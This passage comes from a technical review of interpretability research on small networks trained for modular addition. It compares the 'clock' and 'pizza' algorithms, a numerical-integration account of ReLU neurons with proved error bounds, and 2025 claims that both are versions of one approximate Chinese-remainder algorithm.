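Zhong and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the smoother GeLU, gave a and b separate embeddings, and added an equals sign to the input, as in the original experiment. Across these changes, they still found the same broad pattern of pizzas, clocks and a change from one to the other.

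However, removing attention does not guarantee a pizza. In one design without attention, Zhong and colleagues placed the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of adding them. These networks generally had very high distance irrelevance, and the logits of one example resembled a clock's but were not identical. This fits Gromov's construction, in which each neuron has separate weights for a and b and the dependence on a − b cancels. A high distance irrelevance therefore does not prove that a network multiplies in its attention layer. Giving a and b separate embeddings but still adding them made little difference.

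### The networks outside the comparison

The plots of pizzas and clocks leave out most of the networks that solved the task. Zhong and colleagues included only those with circular embeddings, which they identified with a third score. Let v(l, j) be the value of the l-th principal component of the embedding at the number j. Then

circularity = ¼ Σ_l max_k [ 2 |Σ_j v(l, j) e^(2πijk/p)|² / (p Σ_j v(l, j)²) ],

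where l runs from 1 to 4 and the i in the exponent is the imaginary unit. The expression in square brackets is the share of one component's strength at frequency k. The score takes the best frequency for each of the first four components and averages the four shares. It equals 1 if all four are pure waves. Model A and Model B both scored about 99.8%, and the cut-off was 99.5%.

| Layers | Share of successful runs with circular embeddings |
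|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

Nearly two-thirds of the one-layer transformers and about nine in ten of the deeper ones failed the test, although all of them answered every validation pair correctly. The boundary between pizzas and clocks therefore describes a minority of the trained networks. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the one-layer runs without the filter, the plot was noisier.

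Zhong and colleagues report little about the excluded networks. In one, the first principal component looked like a line after they put the numbers in a suitable order. In another, the first three components traced a three-dimensional Lissajous-like curve, a looping figure made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Non-circular embeddings were more common in deeper networks and also appeared at low attention rates. The paper leaves analysis of these embeddings to future work, so its label "non-circular algorithms" refers to a group of embeddings rather than a procedure that anyone has worked out.

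Many of these networks quite possibly used ordinary circles. Zhong and colleagues call an embedding non-circular if it forms no circle in any plane, but their score uses only the first four principal components. 575-lab's network had four clean circles, but it would probably have failed the 99.5% test because its principal components mixed several frequencies and hid them.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, similarly trace Lissajous-like shapes to principal components that belong to different frequencies. They also found that single-frequency waves fit the first-layer neurons of both kinds of transformer well, at every depth they tried. This makes it less likely that most of the excluded runs learned a completely different algorithm, though the 2025 networks were newly trained with other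 settings. The direct test would be to project the embeddings of the excluded 2023 networks onto the plane of each frequency and repeat the fits of both formulas.

### Whether the original network was a clock

Zhong and colleagues accept, without re-analysing it, that the p = 113 network used the clock algorithm, and they treat Model B as a network of the same kind. Their result refutes the broader expectation that similar networks trained on the same task will always find that algorithm.

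The original network might still have partly used the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues describe multiplication by attention as crucial to the clock, but at three of the original network's five key frequencies, the ReLU neurons apparently did the multiplication, as they do in a pizza.

The published fits are evidence against a pure pizza algorithm at those frequencies. If the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| were present in full, a single wave in a + b could explain at most about 81% of the variance in the corresponding direction of the neurons. Nanda and colleagues measured at least 93.2% in every direction. The unexplained variance could still include a weaker dependence on a − b.

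The case is less clear for their run trained on 80% of the pairs, the same share that Zhong and colleagues used. The clock formula fitted that network's logits poorly. A factor that depends on a − b is an obvious candidate for the unexplained variance, and fitting the pizza formula to the network would test this. However, the directions in its neurons look normal, which does not obviously support the idea.

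The pizza algorithm can be seen as a variation of Fourier multiplication because it uses the same circles and ends with the same cosine in a + b − c, multiplied by an extra factor. Under a stricter definition, it is a different algorithm because it never multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b and has weak spots that the clock lacks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued that the distinction is mistaken, partly using the checkpoints that Zhong and colleagues had released.

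## How the ReLU layer computes the answer: the numerical-integration account

After a network averages its two inputs on a circle, its ReLU neurons must still double the resulting angle. Zhong et al. and Nanda et al. both fitted trigonometric formulas to the neurons' combined output, but neither showed how the trained neurons produce it.

Yip and colleagues derive the wave for networks of the pizza type. In their account, the layer approximates an integral (the area under a curve) by adding up thin rectangles, one per neuron. Yip, Agrawal and Gross had presented the idea at a workshop in *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (2024). Chan, a co-author of the 2023 paper, joined them for the fuller paper of December 2024, so this check is only partly independent of the original team.

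### From neurons to an integral

Take the neurons of one frequency k, and write w for 2πk/p as before. A neuron with phase φ receives the average of cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), which equals

cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

Its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + 2φ), with twice the input phase. The factor in a − b is the same for every neuron in the group, so its size can move outside the ReLU. What remains is the sum

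Σᵢ vᵢ · ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(wc + 2φᵢ),

where vᵢ is the neuron's strength, the size of its input wave times the size of its output wave. Now treat vᵢ as the width of a rectangle and the rest of the term as its height. The phase φᵢ determines where on the curve the neuron takes its height. If the phases cover the circle, the sum approximates

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ

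over a full turn, from −π to π.

Substituting θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ makes this easy to solve. The function repeats every full turn, so the limits can stay as they are, and the integral becomes

∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)) dθ.

The second cosine splits into cos 2θ · cos(w(a + b − c)) and sin 2θ · sin(w(a + b − c)). The sine part integrates to zero, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. ReLU(cos θ) is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, which leaves

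cos(w(a + b − c)) · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

If cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, the ReLU receives −cos θ instead. Shifting θ by half a turn undoes the minus sign and leaves cos 2θ unchanged, so the result is again ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)). Putting back the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| gives the pizza logit formula.

Without the doubled output phase, the phases would not cancel, and neurons at different points on the circle would give the highest scores to different candidates.

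### Five neurons

Suppose a = b = c = 0, so that the exact integral is ⅔, or 0.667. Five neurons with evenly spaced phases give five heights.

| Phase φ | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |

The heights add up to 0.5. Each rectangle has a width of 2π/5, about 1.257, so the total area is 0.628, which is 6% below the exact value of 0.667. For the correct candidate, the exact value is the same for every a + b, but changing a + b shifts the curve relative to the five phases and changes the error. The next table gives the range of results for the correct candidate.

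| Evenly spaced neurons | Lowest result | Highest result | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.628 | 0.739 | 10.8% |
| 9 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 3.1% |
| 15 | 0.663 | 0.674 | 1.1% |
| 45 | 0.666 | 0.667 | 0.1% |

More neurons make the rectangles narrower, so the curve deviates less from each rectangle's height. Tripling the number of neurons cuts the error to roughly a ninth. Odd numbers of neurons work better than even ones. Six neurons give results from 0.524 to 0.907, worse than five, because they form three opposite pairs and both members of a pair sample the same point of the curve. Pearce and colleagues also found five evenly spaced directions in their smallest ReLU network.

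Random phases also work if there are enough of them, though the error shrinks more slowly. Gromov had only experimental support for using his weights with ReLU. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* now proves that with independent random phases for a and b, the chance of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the layer widens. Because the two inputs have separate phases, the proof covers a relative of the pizza network, not the pizza network itself.

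### What the trained networks look like

Yip and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. Each had 512 neurons and a fixed attention weight of ½ on each number, and was trained on 80% of the pairs for p = 59. (The paper's background section accidentally swaps the attention rates of the clock and pizza networks.) Most of the analysis concerns one network, with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

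In that network, a single frequency accounts for over 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs and over 98% in most neurons' output weights. The output phases are almost exactly double the input phases. The phases cover the circle, but unevenly. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about what random scatter would produce.

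Even so, the sum at frequency 12 stays within about 5% of the integral. With random phases and equal widths, a sum over about 116 neurons would typically differ from the integral by 20% or more. Presumably the rectangles are wider where neurons are scarce, which compensates for the uneven phases.

The other seeds fit the account less uniformly. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights (leaving aside neurons dominated by a constant). Another 27 networks had fewer than ten neurons that broke this pattern. Of the 100 networks without exceptions, 78 had closely doubled phases at all their key frequencies. Yip and colleagues calculated integration errors only for these 100 networks, and all the errors they measured were below 10% for 295 of the 358 key frequencies. That supports their conclusion that most of the networks integrate in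 this way, but the calculation leaves out a third of the networks.

Independent evidence supports a central part of the account. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. The x half contributes nothing to the integral, because cos θ cos 2θ averages to zero over a full turn, so the |x| half must supply the whole result. (An appendix to the paper swaps the two integrals.) A separate team at Yale, He and colleagues, tested this on their own ReLU network by replacing the activation function after training. The network still answered every pair correctly with |x| or x², but with plain x its accuracy fell to 4.1%, about the level of guessing among 23 answers. They also found that the doubled phases were spread almost uniformly around the circle.

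He and colleagues worked out what happens when squaring neurons cover every frequency equally. The network's scores are flat except for a peak at the correct answer and two smaller peaks, about half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 4 modulo 23, the smaller peaks are at the wrong answers 6 and 8. These peaks come from the factor in a − b, and they do no harm as long as the weights are large enough to make the network confident in the correct answer despite the reduced gap between scores.

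### Proving an error bound

Yip and colleagues measured the integration error by trying every value of a + b, and also proved an upper limit on it without running the network. With ReLU replaced by |x|, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the sampled phase. They added up the largest possible discrepancy for every neuron and included an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled. The resulting limit holds for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c.

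| Key frequency | Measured error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral. A bound of 100% would be worthless, since guessing zero achieves it. The proved bounds are lower than that, but they are still roughly 11 to 16 times the measured errors. They are loose mainly because the proof assumes that all the discrepancies add up, whereas many of them cancel in the network. For evenly spaced phases, the bound is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, while the real error is inversely proportional to the square of that number.

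Checking all 3,481 input pairs directly takes little compute and gives a far better answer, so the proof is useful at this size only as a test of the explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. Here, the calculation takes one pass through the neurons' phases and widths instead of evaluating the layer on every input.

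An FVE figure is weaker evidence than the proved limit for two reasons. First, FVE is an average, so a formula can explain 99% of the variance and still fail badly on a few inputs, whereas a proof of this kind covers the worst case, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) emphasises. Second, researchers compute FVE from the outputs, so it would be just as high if the formula were right but the account of the neurons were wrong. The proved limit depends on that account and would rise above 100% if the phases left large gaps or were not doubled.

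But the proof omits the x/2 term in ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the neurons' bias terms and the skip connections around the layer, all of which Yip and colleagues list as future work. They also have not proved that the network answers correctly. Wu and colleagues attempt to prove this kind of accuracy for permutation groups.

### Doubled frequencies and clock-like logits

The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the main network's logits and the pizza formula only 86%, although the integral predicts the pizza formula, which should therefore have fit better. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that comes from the |x| half of ReLU, the clock formula explained 85% of the variance and the pizza formula 99%.

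They trace the difference to a weaker wave in each neuron's input. In most neurons the second-strongest frequency is twice the main one, so neurons of frequency 12 also carry some of frequency 24. Its phase is about twice the main phase plus half a turn. This was true of the frequencies of about 84% of neurons across the other seeds. The extra wave adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

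which is the formula for the accompanying circles that Zhong and colleagues had found.

The x half of ReLU carries this term. It passes the doubled wave on unchanged, and the output weights pick it out because their phases are doubled too. This also fills a gap in the derivation. Yip and colleagues apply ReLU to the doubled wave alone, but a real neuron applies it to the sum of both waves. The x half acts on each wave separately, so their simplification is exact for that half.

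For example, if the extra term has a quarter of the main term's strength, the correct answer's score rises from about 0 to 0.25 for nearly opposite numbers and drops from 1 to 0.75 when a = b. The score then depends less on a − b, and if it didn't depend on a − b at all, the formula would be the clock formula. A network can therefore produce clock-like logits without multiplying anything in its attention layer.

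This does not contradict the 99% fits that Zhong and colleagues got for the pizza formula. They fitted one circle at a time, which removed the doubled frequencies. Their Model A also barely used its accompanying circles. It was trained with a weight decay of 2, compared with 0.01 here, and weaker weight decay may let the doubled waves persist.

### Other networks

The derivation assumes fixed attention, cosine-shaped weights and equal treatment of a and b. The ReLU network in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, with 256 neurons and p = 97, doesn't meet the last two assumptions, because its input weights are close to square waves and it has separate weights for a and b. Yip and colleagues generalize the integral to other wave shapes in an appendix, but their version still requires neurons to respond to a and b in the same way.

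It is less clear whether the account applies to the original p = 113 transformer, whose attention varies with the input. One sign that it may is a sixth frequency in that network's embedding, 31, which Nanda and Lieberum could not explain. Doubling 41 gives 82, which is the same frequency as 31 modulo 113, and 41 is one of the three key frequencies at which attention apparently supplied no products. This may be a coincidence, since a stray frequency would match the double of some key frequency about one time in ten. Comparing the phases of the two waves in the released checkpoint would be a simple test. If the ReLU neurons work as they do in the pizza networks, the phase at the doubled frequency should be twice the phase at 41, plus half a turn.

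## The claim that clock and pizza are one algorithm

In two papers from 2025, McCracken and colleagues (May) and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (December) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and McCracken share first authorship of both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Most of the authors were at McGill University or Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. None belonged to the original team or to the MIT group that found the pizza, so the papers are an outside check on both groups.

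The question matters beyond this task because it bears on the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar mechanisms. If it is true, understanding one network helps us understand others. Zhong and colleagues' two networks looked like a counterexample on a task with only 3,481 possible inputs.

### Remainders, exact and approximate

McCracken and colleagues base their account on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, 50 + 51 modulo 91 splits into a sum modulo 7 and a sum modulo 13, since 91 = 7 × 13.

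- Modulo 7, the two numbers leave remainders 1 and 2, so the sum leaves 3. The candidates are 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87.
- Modulo 13, they leave 11 and 12, so the sum leaves 10. The candidates are 10, 23, 36 and so on up to 88.

Only 10 is on both lists, which matches 101 modulo 91. Each list is a coset, and a wave can pick out a coset exactly if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. At n = 91, for example, the wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers, so it has the same value at 10, 23 and 36.

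A prime modulus has no such frequencies, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the definition of a coset. For a frequency k, let d be the number for which k × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Adding d to a number moves it by the smallest possible step around the circle of that frequency. With p = 59 and k = 15, d is 4, because 15 × 4 = 60. So 26, 30, 34, 38 and 42 are neighbours on the circle, and a run of neighbours like this is an approximate coset. If the wave peaks at 34, its value is 0.994 at 30 and 38, and 0.977 at 26 and 42.

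In the "approximate Chinese remainder theorem", each frequency gives high scores to a run of candidates centred on the right answer, and the network adds up the scores. Only the right answer is at the centre of every run. With m frequencies of equal strength, the score h(c) of candidate c is the logit formula from 2023 with all the coefficients set to 1. The account adds an argument about how many frequencies a network needs and the claim that every architecture builds the formula from the same kind of neuron.

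McCracken and colleagues prove that such neurons are active only on approximate cosets, or on combinations of them in later layers. This result has little content, because an approximate coset can have any length and every wave is positive on some run of neighbours. They acknowledge in an appendix that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem, so it cannot distinguish between two algorithms that both use waves.

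The evidence from composite moduli is also mixed. One network trained with n = 91 had groups of neurons at frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42. Both 35 and 42 are multiples of 7, so their waves depend only on the remainder modulo 13. No group provides the remainder modulo 7 that the exact theorem requires, so the waves at 25 and 8 have to separate the seven remaining candidates.

Over 100,000 seeds at n = 91, networks showed no preference for frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, but at n = 66 they did. McCracken and colleagues count both findings as strong evidence for their account, which suggests that the account makes no firm prediction about this preference.

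### Why a few frequencies are enough

For p = 113, a given wrong answer gets a cosine above 0.5 from 18 of the 56 frequencies, or about a third. If at least one of its cosines is 0.5 or lower, its score is at least 0.5 below the right answer's. With five frequencies drawn independently at random, the chance that all five cosines are above 0.5 is about 0.34%. The 112 wrong answers form 56 pairs with equal scores, so the chance that any of them scores within 0.5 of the right answer is at most 56 × 0.34%, or about 19%.

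Each extra frequency cuts this chance to about a third, while doubling p only doubles the number of wrong answers. The number of frequencies therefore needs to grow only logarithmically with p.

McCracken and colleagues ask for a lead that grows with m. According to their theorem, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

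For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln n. At n = 113, ln n ≈ 4.7, so five frequencies should suffice, which is the number the original transformer used. The match is partly luck, since 99% certainty would require nine. McCracken and colleagues say it is not clear which values of ρ and δ best describe a real network.

The proof is heuristic, and one of its steps errs in the wrong direction. That step replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is never smaller, so it overstates how far the wrong answers score below the correct one. The counting argument above avoids this step and still gives logarithmic growth for a fixed margin, so the general conclusion holds.

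A more relevant limitation is that h(c) has no factor in a − b. The pizza's factor can shrink the lead greatly, so the theorem does not directly cover pizza networks. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) reports in its abstract that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically in both kinds of transformer, with nearly identical constants, although one would expect pizza networks to need more. This is modest evidence that the trained networks are more alike than the two formulas suggest.

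The experiments behind this finding covered moduli up to 4,013 for transformers and 4,999 for networks without attention. McCracken and colleagues also tested what makes a network use few frequencies. Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer learned all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, as Gromov had found. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, so a shared embedding is not the only possible cause. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the reduction happens. The theorem does not explain it, because more frequencies would give a larger lead.

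### Simple neurons

A neuron's preactivation is the weighted sum it receives before ReLU. McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its preactivation is close to

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R),

one wave in a plus one wave in b, at the same frequency but possibly with different phases. This is a degree-1 formula, meaning that it contains no products of waves. An ideal simple neuron also has an output wave with phase φ_L + φ_R, which is Gromov's phase rule.

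They tested the formula on networks with one to four hidden layers, with and without attention. For each architecture they trained ten seeds at every combination of ten learning rates and a range of weight decays up to 0.001, replaced the neurons with fitted waves, and checked whether accuracy stayed at 100%. In networks without attention, degree-1 waves were enough in every layer across most of the grid. In transformers they were enough in the first layer, but many neurons in later layers also needed waves in a + b.

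They also trained 500 networks of each kind at several widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. Single waves fitted the wider networks better, and more neurons in the narrower ones carried a second frequency. Another exception appeared at n = 91, where about a quarter of the networks without attention contained neurons that mixed several multiples of one frequency. In the network they examined, deleting a whole group of four such neurons barely affected accuracy.

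McCracken and colleagues present the degree-1 fits as a correction to Nanda and colleagues, who had fitted degree-2 polynomials to 433 of 512 neurons. But the two groups measured different things. The 2023 polynomials describe a neuron's output after ReLU, while the 2025 waves describe its input. ReLU turns a degree-1 input into an output with degree-2 terms, and for an exact simple neuron without a bias one can calculate the result:

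| Formula fitted to the neuron's output | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Waves in a and in b only | 74% |
| The same waves plus their products | 96% |

Nanda and colleagues counted a neuron as well explained if the polynomial accounted for over 85% of its variance. A network made entirely of simple neurons would easily meet that threshold. The 2023 fits therefore do not show that products existed before ReLU, though the polynomials could still be right given the 2025 fits.

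A degree-2 polynomial contains the degree-1 formula as a special case, so it can never fit the same data worse. The 2025 finding is that the extra terms barely improve the fit to first-layer inputs. McCracken and colleagues do not report fits to the original transformer, where attention seemed to supply some products.

### Equal phases make a disc, independent phases a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues study all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together. They treat the neurons' preactivations for each input pair as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and ask what shape the points for all p² pairs make.

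Expanding a simple neuron with the addition identities gives

cos φ_L cos wa − sin φ_L sin wa + cos φ_R cos wb − sin φ_R sin wb.

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, with the shared value φ, this simplifies to

cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb).

Every neuron then depends on the inputs only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. These points fill a disc.

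If the phases vary independently, this simplification is not possible. The neurons together preserve four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which give the positions of a and b on two separate circles. These two positions define a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of the two circles flattens the torus into the disc and loses information. Pairs at opposite points on the circle all land at the centre of the disc, but they remain distinct on the torus.

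The published theorem has two problems. It assumes that the pairs of phases cover a region with positive area, which rules out its own first case, because equal phases lie on a line. It also gives a torus whenever the phases are not equal, but if φ_R exceeds φ_L by the same fixed amount in every neuron, the points form a disc in which b's circle is rotated by that amount. Both problems are easy to repair, and the algebra for the two main cases is correct.

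The theorem cannot rule out that trained networks use the clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remark that the clock's representation is impossible under their assumptions, but one of those assumptions is that all the neurons are simple. A simple neuron has no products in its input, so the assumption already excludes a clock whose attention layer multiplies. The case against the clock therefore depends on measurements of trained networks.

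### The checkpoints from 2023

The most direct of these measurements uses Model A and Model B, the pizza and clock networks that Zhong and colleagues released. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the neurons of one frequency in each network, 17 in the pizza and 21 in the clock, and applied principal component analysis to their preactivations. They did the same for two new networks without attention, one that adds the embeddings of a and b and one that concatenates them.

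In the clock, the pizza and the network that adds embeddings, two components explained more than 99% of the variance. In the side-by-side network, four components each explained about 25%, as expected for a torus.

The 99% figure alone is not enough to tell a clock from a pizza, because a clock that adds the angles before the ReLU layer would produce the points (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)), which also need only two dimensions. But those points would lie on a circle with an empty middle, while Model B's points fill a disc, as Model A's do. This is good evidence that Model B's attention layer does not add the angles at frequency 21.

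The figure limits how far the phases can differ. If a simple neuron's two phases differ by Δ, a fraction sin²(Δ/2) of its variance falls outside the disc. That fraction is 1% when the phases differ by about 11°, or two steps on a circle of 59. The neurons in Model B may therefore have slightly different phases for a and b, and this measurement does not show whether the remaining 1% matters for the answer.

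Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also added up the neurons' outputs after ReLU. In both transformers, the total fell as a and b moved apart on the circle. They conclude that the logits must depend on a − b as well, since the output weights are the same for every input. That doesn't follow, because fixed weights can combine neurons so that the dependence cancels. Yip and colleagues found clock-like logits even in a network with constant attention.

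### Phases and holes in newly trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many one-layer networks with p = 59, rather than relying on single checkpoints, and recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks on the diagonal a = b. The peaks lay on or near this diagonal in both kinds of transformer, with a modest spread. They lay exactly on it in the networks that add the two embeddings, and were scattered widely in the networks that place them side by side.

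The paper gives the number of networks inconsistently. The main text describes 703 networks "drawn from our four architectures", while two appendices give 703 for each architecture, or 2,812 in all. The larger figure is more likely, because 703 is not divisible by four and the paper elsewhere refers to thousands of trained networks.

They compared the architectures by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how different two collections of data points are and is 0 for identical distributions. The table also includes their results for the two scores that Zhong and colleagues designed to distinguish clocks from pizzas.

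| Networks compared | Peak position | Peak's distance from a = b | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 0.303 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.389 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 0.632 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
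| Learned attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 0.570 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 0.951 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair in every column. For peak positions, the discrepancy between them is about a fifth of the smaller discrepancy between either one and the side-by-side networks. A figure caption puts it at 0.024 instead of 0.034, but this doesn't affect the argument. All the differences are statistically significant, but even trivial differences would be with thousands of data points.

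For networks with one to three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted holes in the shapes, using 100 seeds for each design. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the networks that add embeddings mostly formed a disc, while the side-by-side networks formed a torus. From the second layer on, the first three designs formed discs or circles, and the side-by-side networks changed directly from a torus to a circle.

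This test fills the gap left by the 99% figure, because a clock's circle in the first layer would have shown up as a loop. The method tends to miss small holes. It reported discs in some of the logits, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a small hole in every case they checked by hand. It should not miss a clean clock's circle, which has no points near its centre.

### Differences that remain

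Gradient symmetricity still separates constant from learned attention, with a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of 0.775. But MMD measures how easily two distributions can be told apart, so two narrow distributions can have a large MMD even if their averages are nearly the same. By MMD, networks with constant attention are further from those that add embeddings than networks with learned attention are, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues draw the opposite ranking from the paper's scatter plots. The 0.775 is therefore good evidence of a systematic difference, but not of a large one.

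The appendix also conflicts with the main text, which argues that both transformers and the networks that add embeddings share the vector-addition disc. The appendix concludes from the large discrepancies in the second and third rows that the transformers are "not performing vector addition". Both statements could be true if the first layer contains a disc and the rest of the network treats it differently, but then the shape of the first layer would not show which algorithm a network uses.

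Some neurons in the networks with learned attention were also not simple. Their inputs combined the usual two waves with a second-order term, a wave in a + b at the same frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mention "a few neurons" without giving a proportion, and describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that cannot supply such terms to all the neurons. The second-order terms reflect the kind of multiplication that the clock account attributes to attention, on a smaller scale, and they did not appear in the networks with constant attention.

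The settings may have made the two architectures more alike. Zhong and colleagues had found that wider networks depend less on attention. One appendix lists 1,024 neurons for the 2025 networks, twice as many as Model A or Model B had, though another lists 512 for some of them. Training used 90% of the pairs, so the results have little bearing on grokking.

Weight decay was also nominally tiny, at 0.000025 for learned attention and 0.000001 for constant attention, compared with 2 in 2023. These figures are not on the same scale, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Adam with a penalty on the size of the weights, whereas the 2023 work used AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grokking Can Be Steered* that Adam rescales such a penalty along with the gradient, so it restrains parameters with small gradients more strongly.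 The two kinds of regularisation clearly differed, but it is hard to say by how much.

The tests on new networks show that ordinary attention often leads to a pizza-like first layer under these settings, but not that it did so under the 2023 settings. The evidence for the 2023 settings is one clock checkpoint, and the published plot covers only one of its frequencies.

### What counts as the same algorithm

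The answer depends on what one compares. For the networks of 2023 and their successors, the evidence looks like this:

| Level of comparison | Clock and pizza | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy | Same | Both add up waves at several frequencies |
| First-layer neurons | Nearly the same | Degree-1 waves fit most inputs in both |
| First-layer representation | Same shape | Both form a disc |
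| Response to a change in one embedding | Different | Gradient symmetricity of 33% in Model B, 99% in Model A |
| Dependence of the logits on a − b | Different | Distance irrelevance of 0.85 in Model B, 0.17 in Model A |

McCracken and colleagues define a model's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network. They compare the approximate Chinese remainder theorem to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that a network can compute its features by "very different pizza or clock circuits". The May paper therefore largely keeps the 2023 distinction between clock and pizza, but treats it as a difference in how networks implement the algorithm.

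Their appendix refers to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physically carries out the solution. It places the approximate theorem at the first level. On that reading, the unification concerns what the networks compute, whereas Zhong and colleagues asked how they compute it.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that the circuits themselves match. They propose that all four architectures approximate the same map, from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers, and differ only in their intermediate steps. But any network that starts with numbers on a circle and ends with the answer on a circle computes this map, so whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on the intermediate steps. The paper's best evidence is that the clock and the pizza share the first of these steps, the disc.

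That finding refutes only one version of the clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take the clock to mean that the network has added the angles by the end of attention, whereas Yip and colleagues describe it as a network whose ReLU layer multiplies its inputs. Nanda and colleagues had found products from attention at only two of the original network's five key frequencies, so a disc in front of the ReLU layer fits most of their results. If the ReLU layer does receive a disc, "multiplying two waves" and "doubling the angle of the midpoint" may be two descriptions of the same neurons.

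The formula for the logits still separates clocks from pizzas, because only the pizza formula depends on a − b. Whether clocks are grouped with pizzas or with the side-by-side networks depends on which part of the computation is compared. Clocks have first layers like those of pizzas and unlike those of the side-by-side networks. However, the logits of the 2023 clocks depend less on a − b than those of pizzas, which groups these clocks with the side-by-side networks.

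A further experiment on Model B could connect these levels by removing everything outside the disc from its preactivations (less than 1% of the variance at frequency 21) and recomputing the logits. If the logits stayed clock-like, the ReLU layer and the output weights would be producing the clock formula from a pizza's input. If they came to depend strongly on a − b, attention's small contribution would be essential. McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with simple ones in their own transformers and found that the models stayed accurate, but accuracy can stay at 100% while the logits change considerably.

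### The reception so far

Both papers passed peer review, McCracken and colleagues' at NeurIPS 2025 and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' at ICLR 2026. In the ICLR abstract, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still claim that both kinds of attention implement the same algorithm. No published reply from Zhong and colleagues has been found.

Later researchers have not settled on one usage. In June 2026, Nguyen described the clock and the pizza as evidence that several algorithms exist for the same task, and cited the approximate Chinese remainder theorem as a framework that unifies them. Sager and colleagues in Zurich count two networks as having the same algorithm if they share the Fourier-based computation, which would cover both the clock and the pizza. They still tested their networks for the pizza and ruled it out, with distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 at p = 31.

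Those networks receive a and b side by side, so one would expect separate phases for a and b to give them high scores. Sager and colleagues also note that explained variance alone cannot distinguish the two algorithms.

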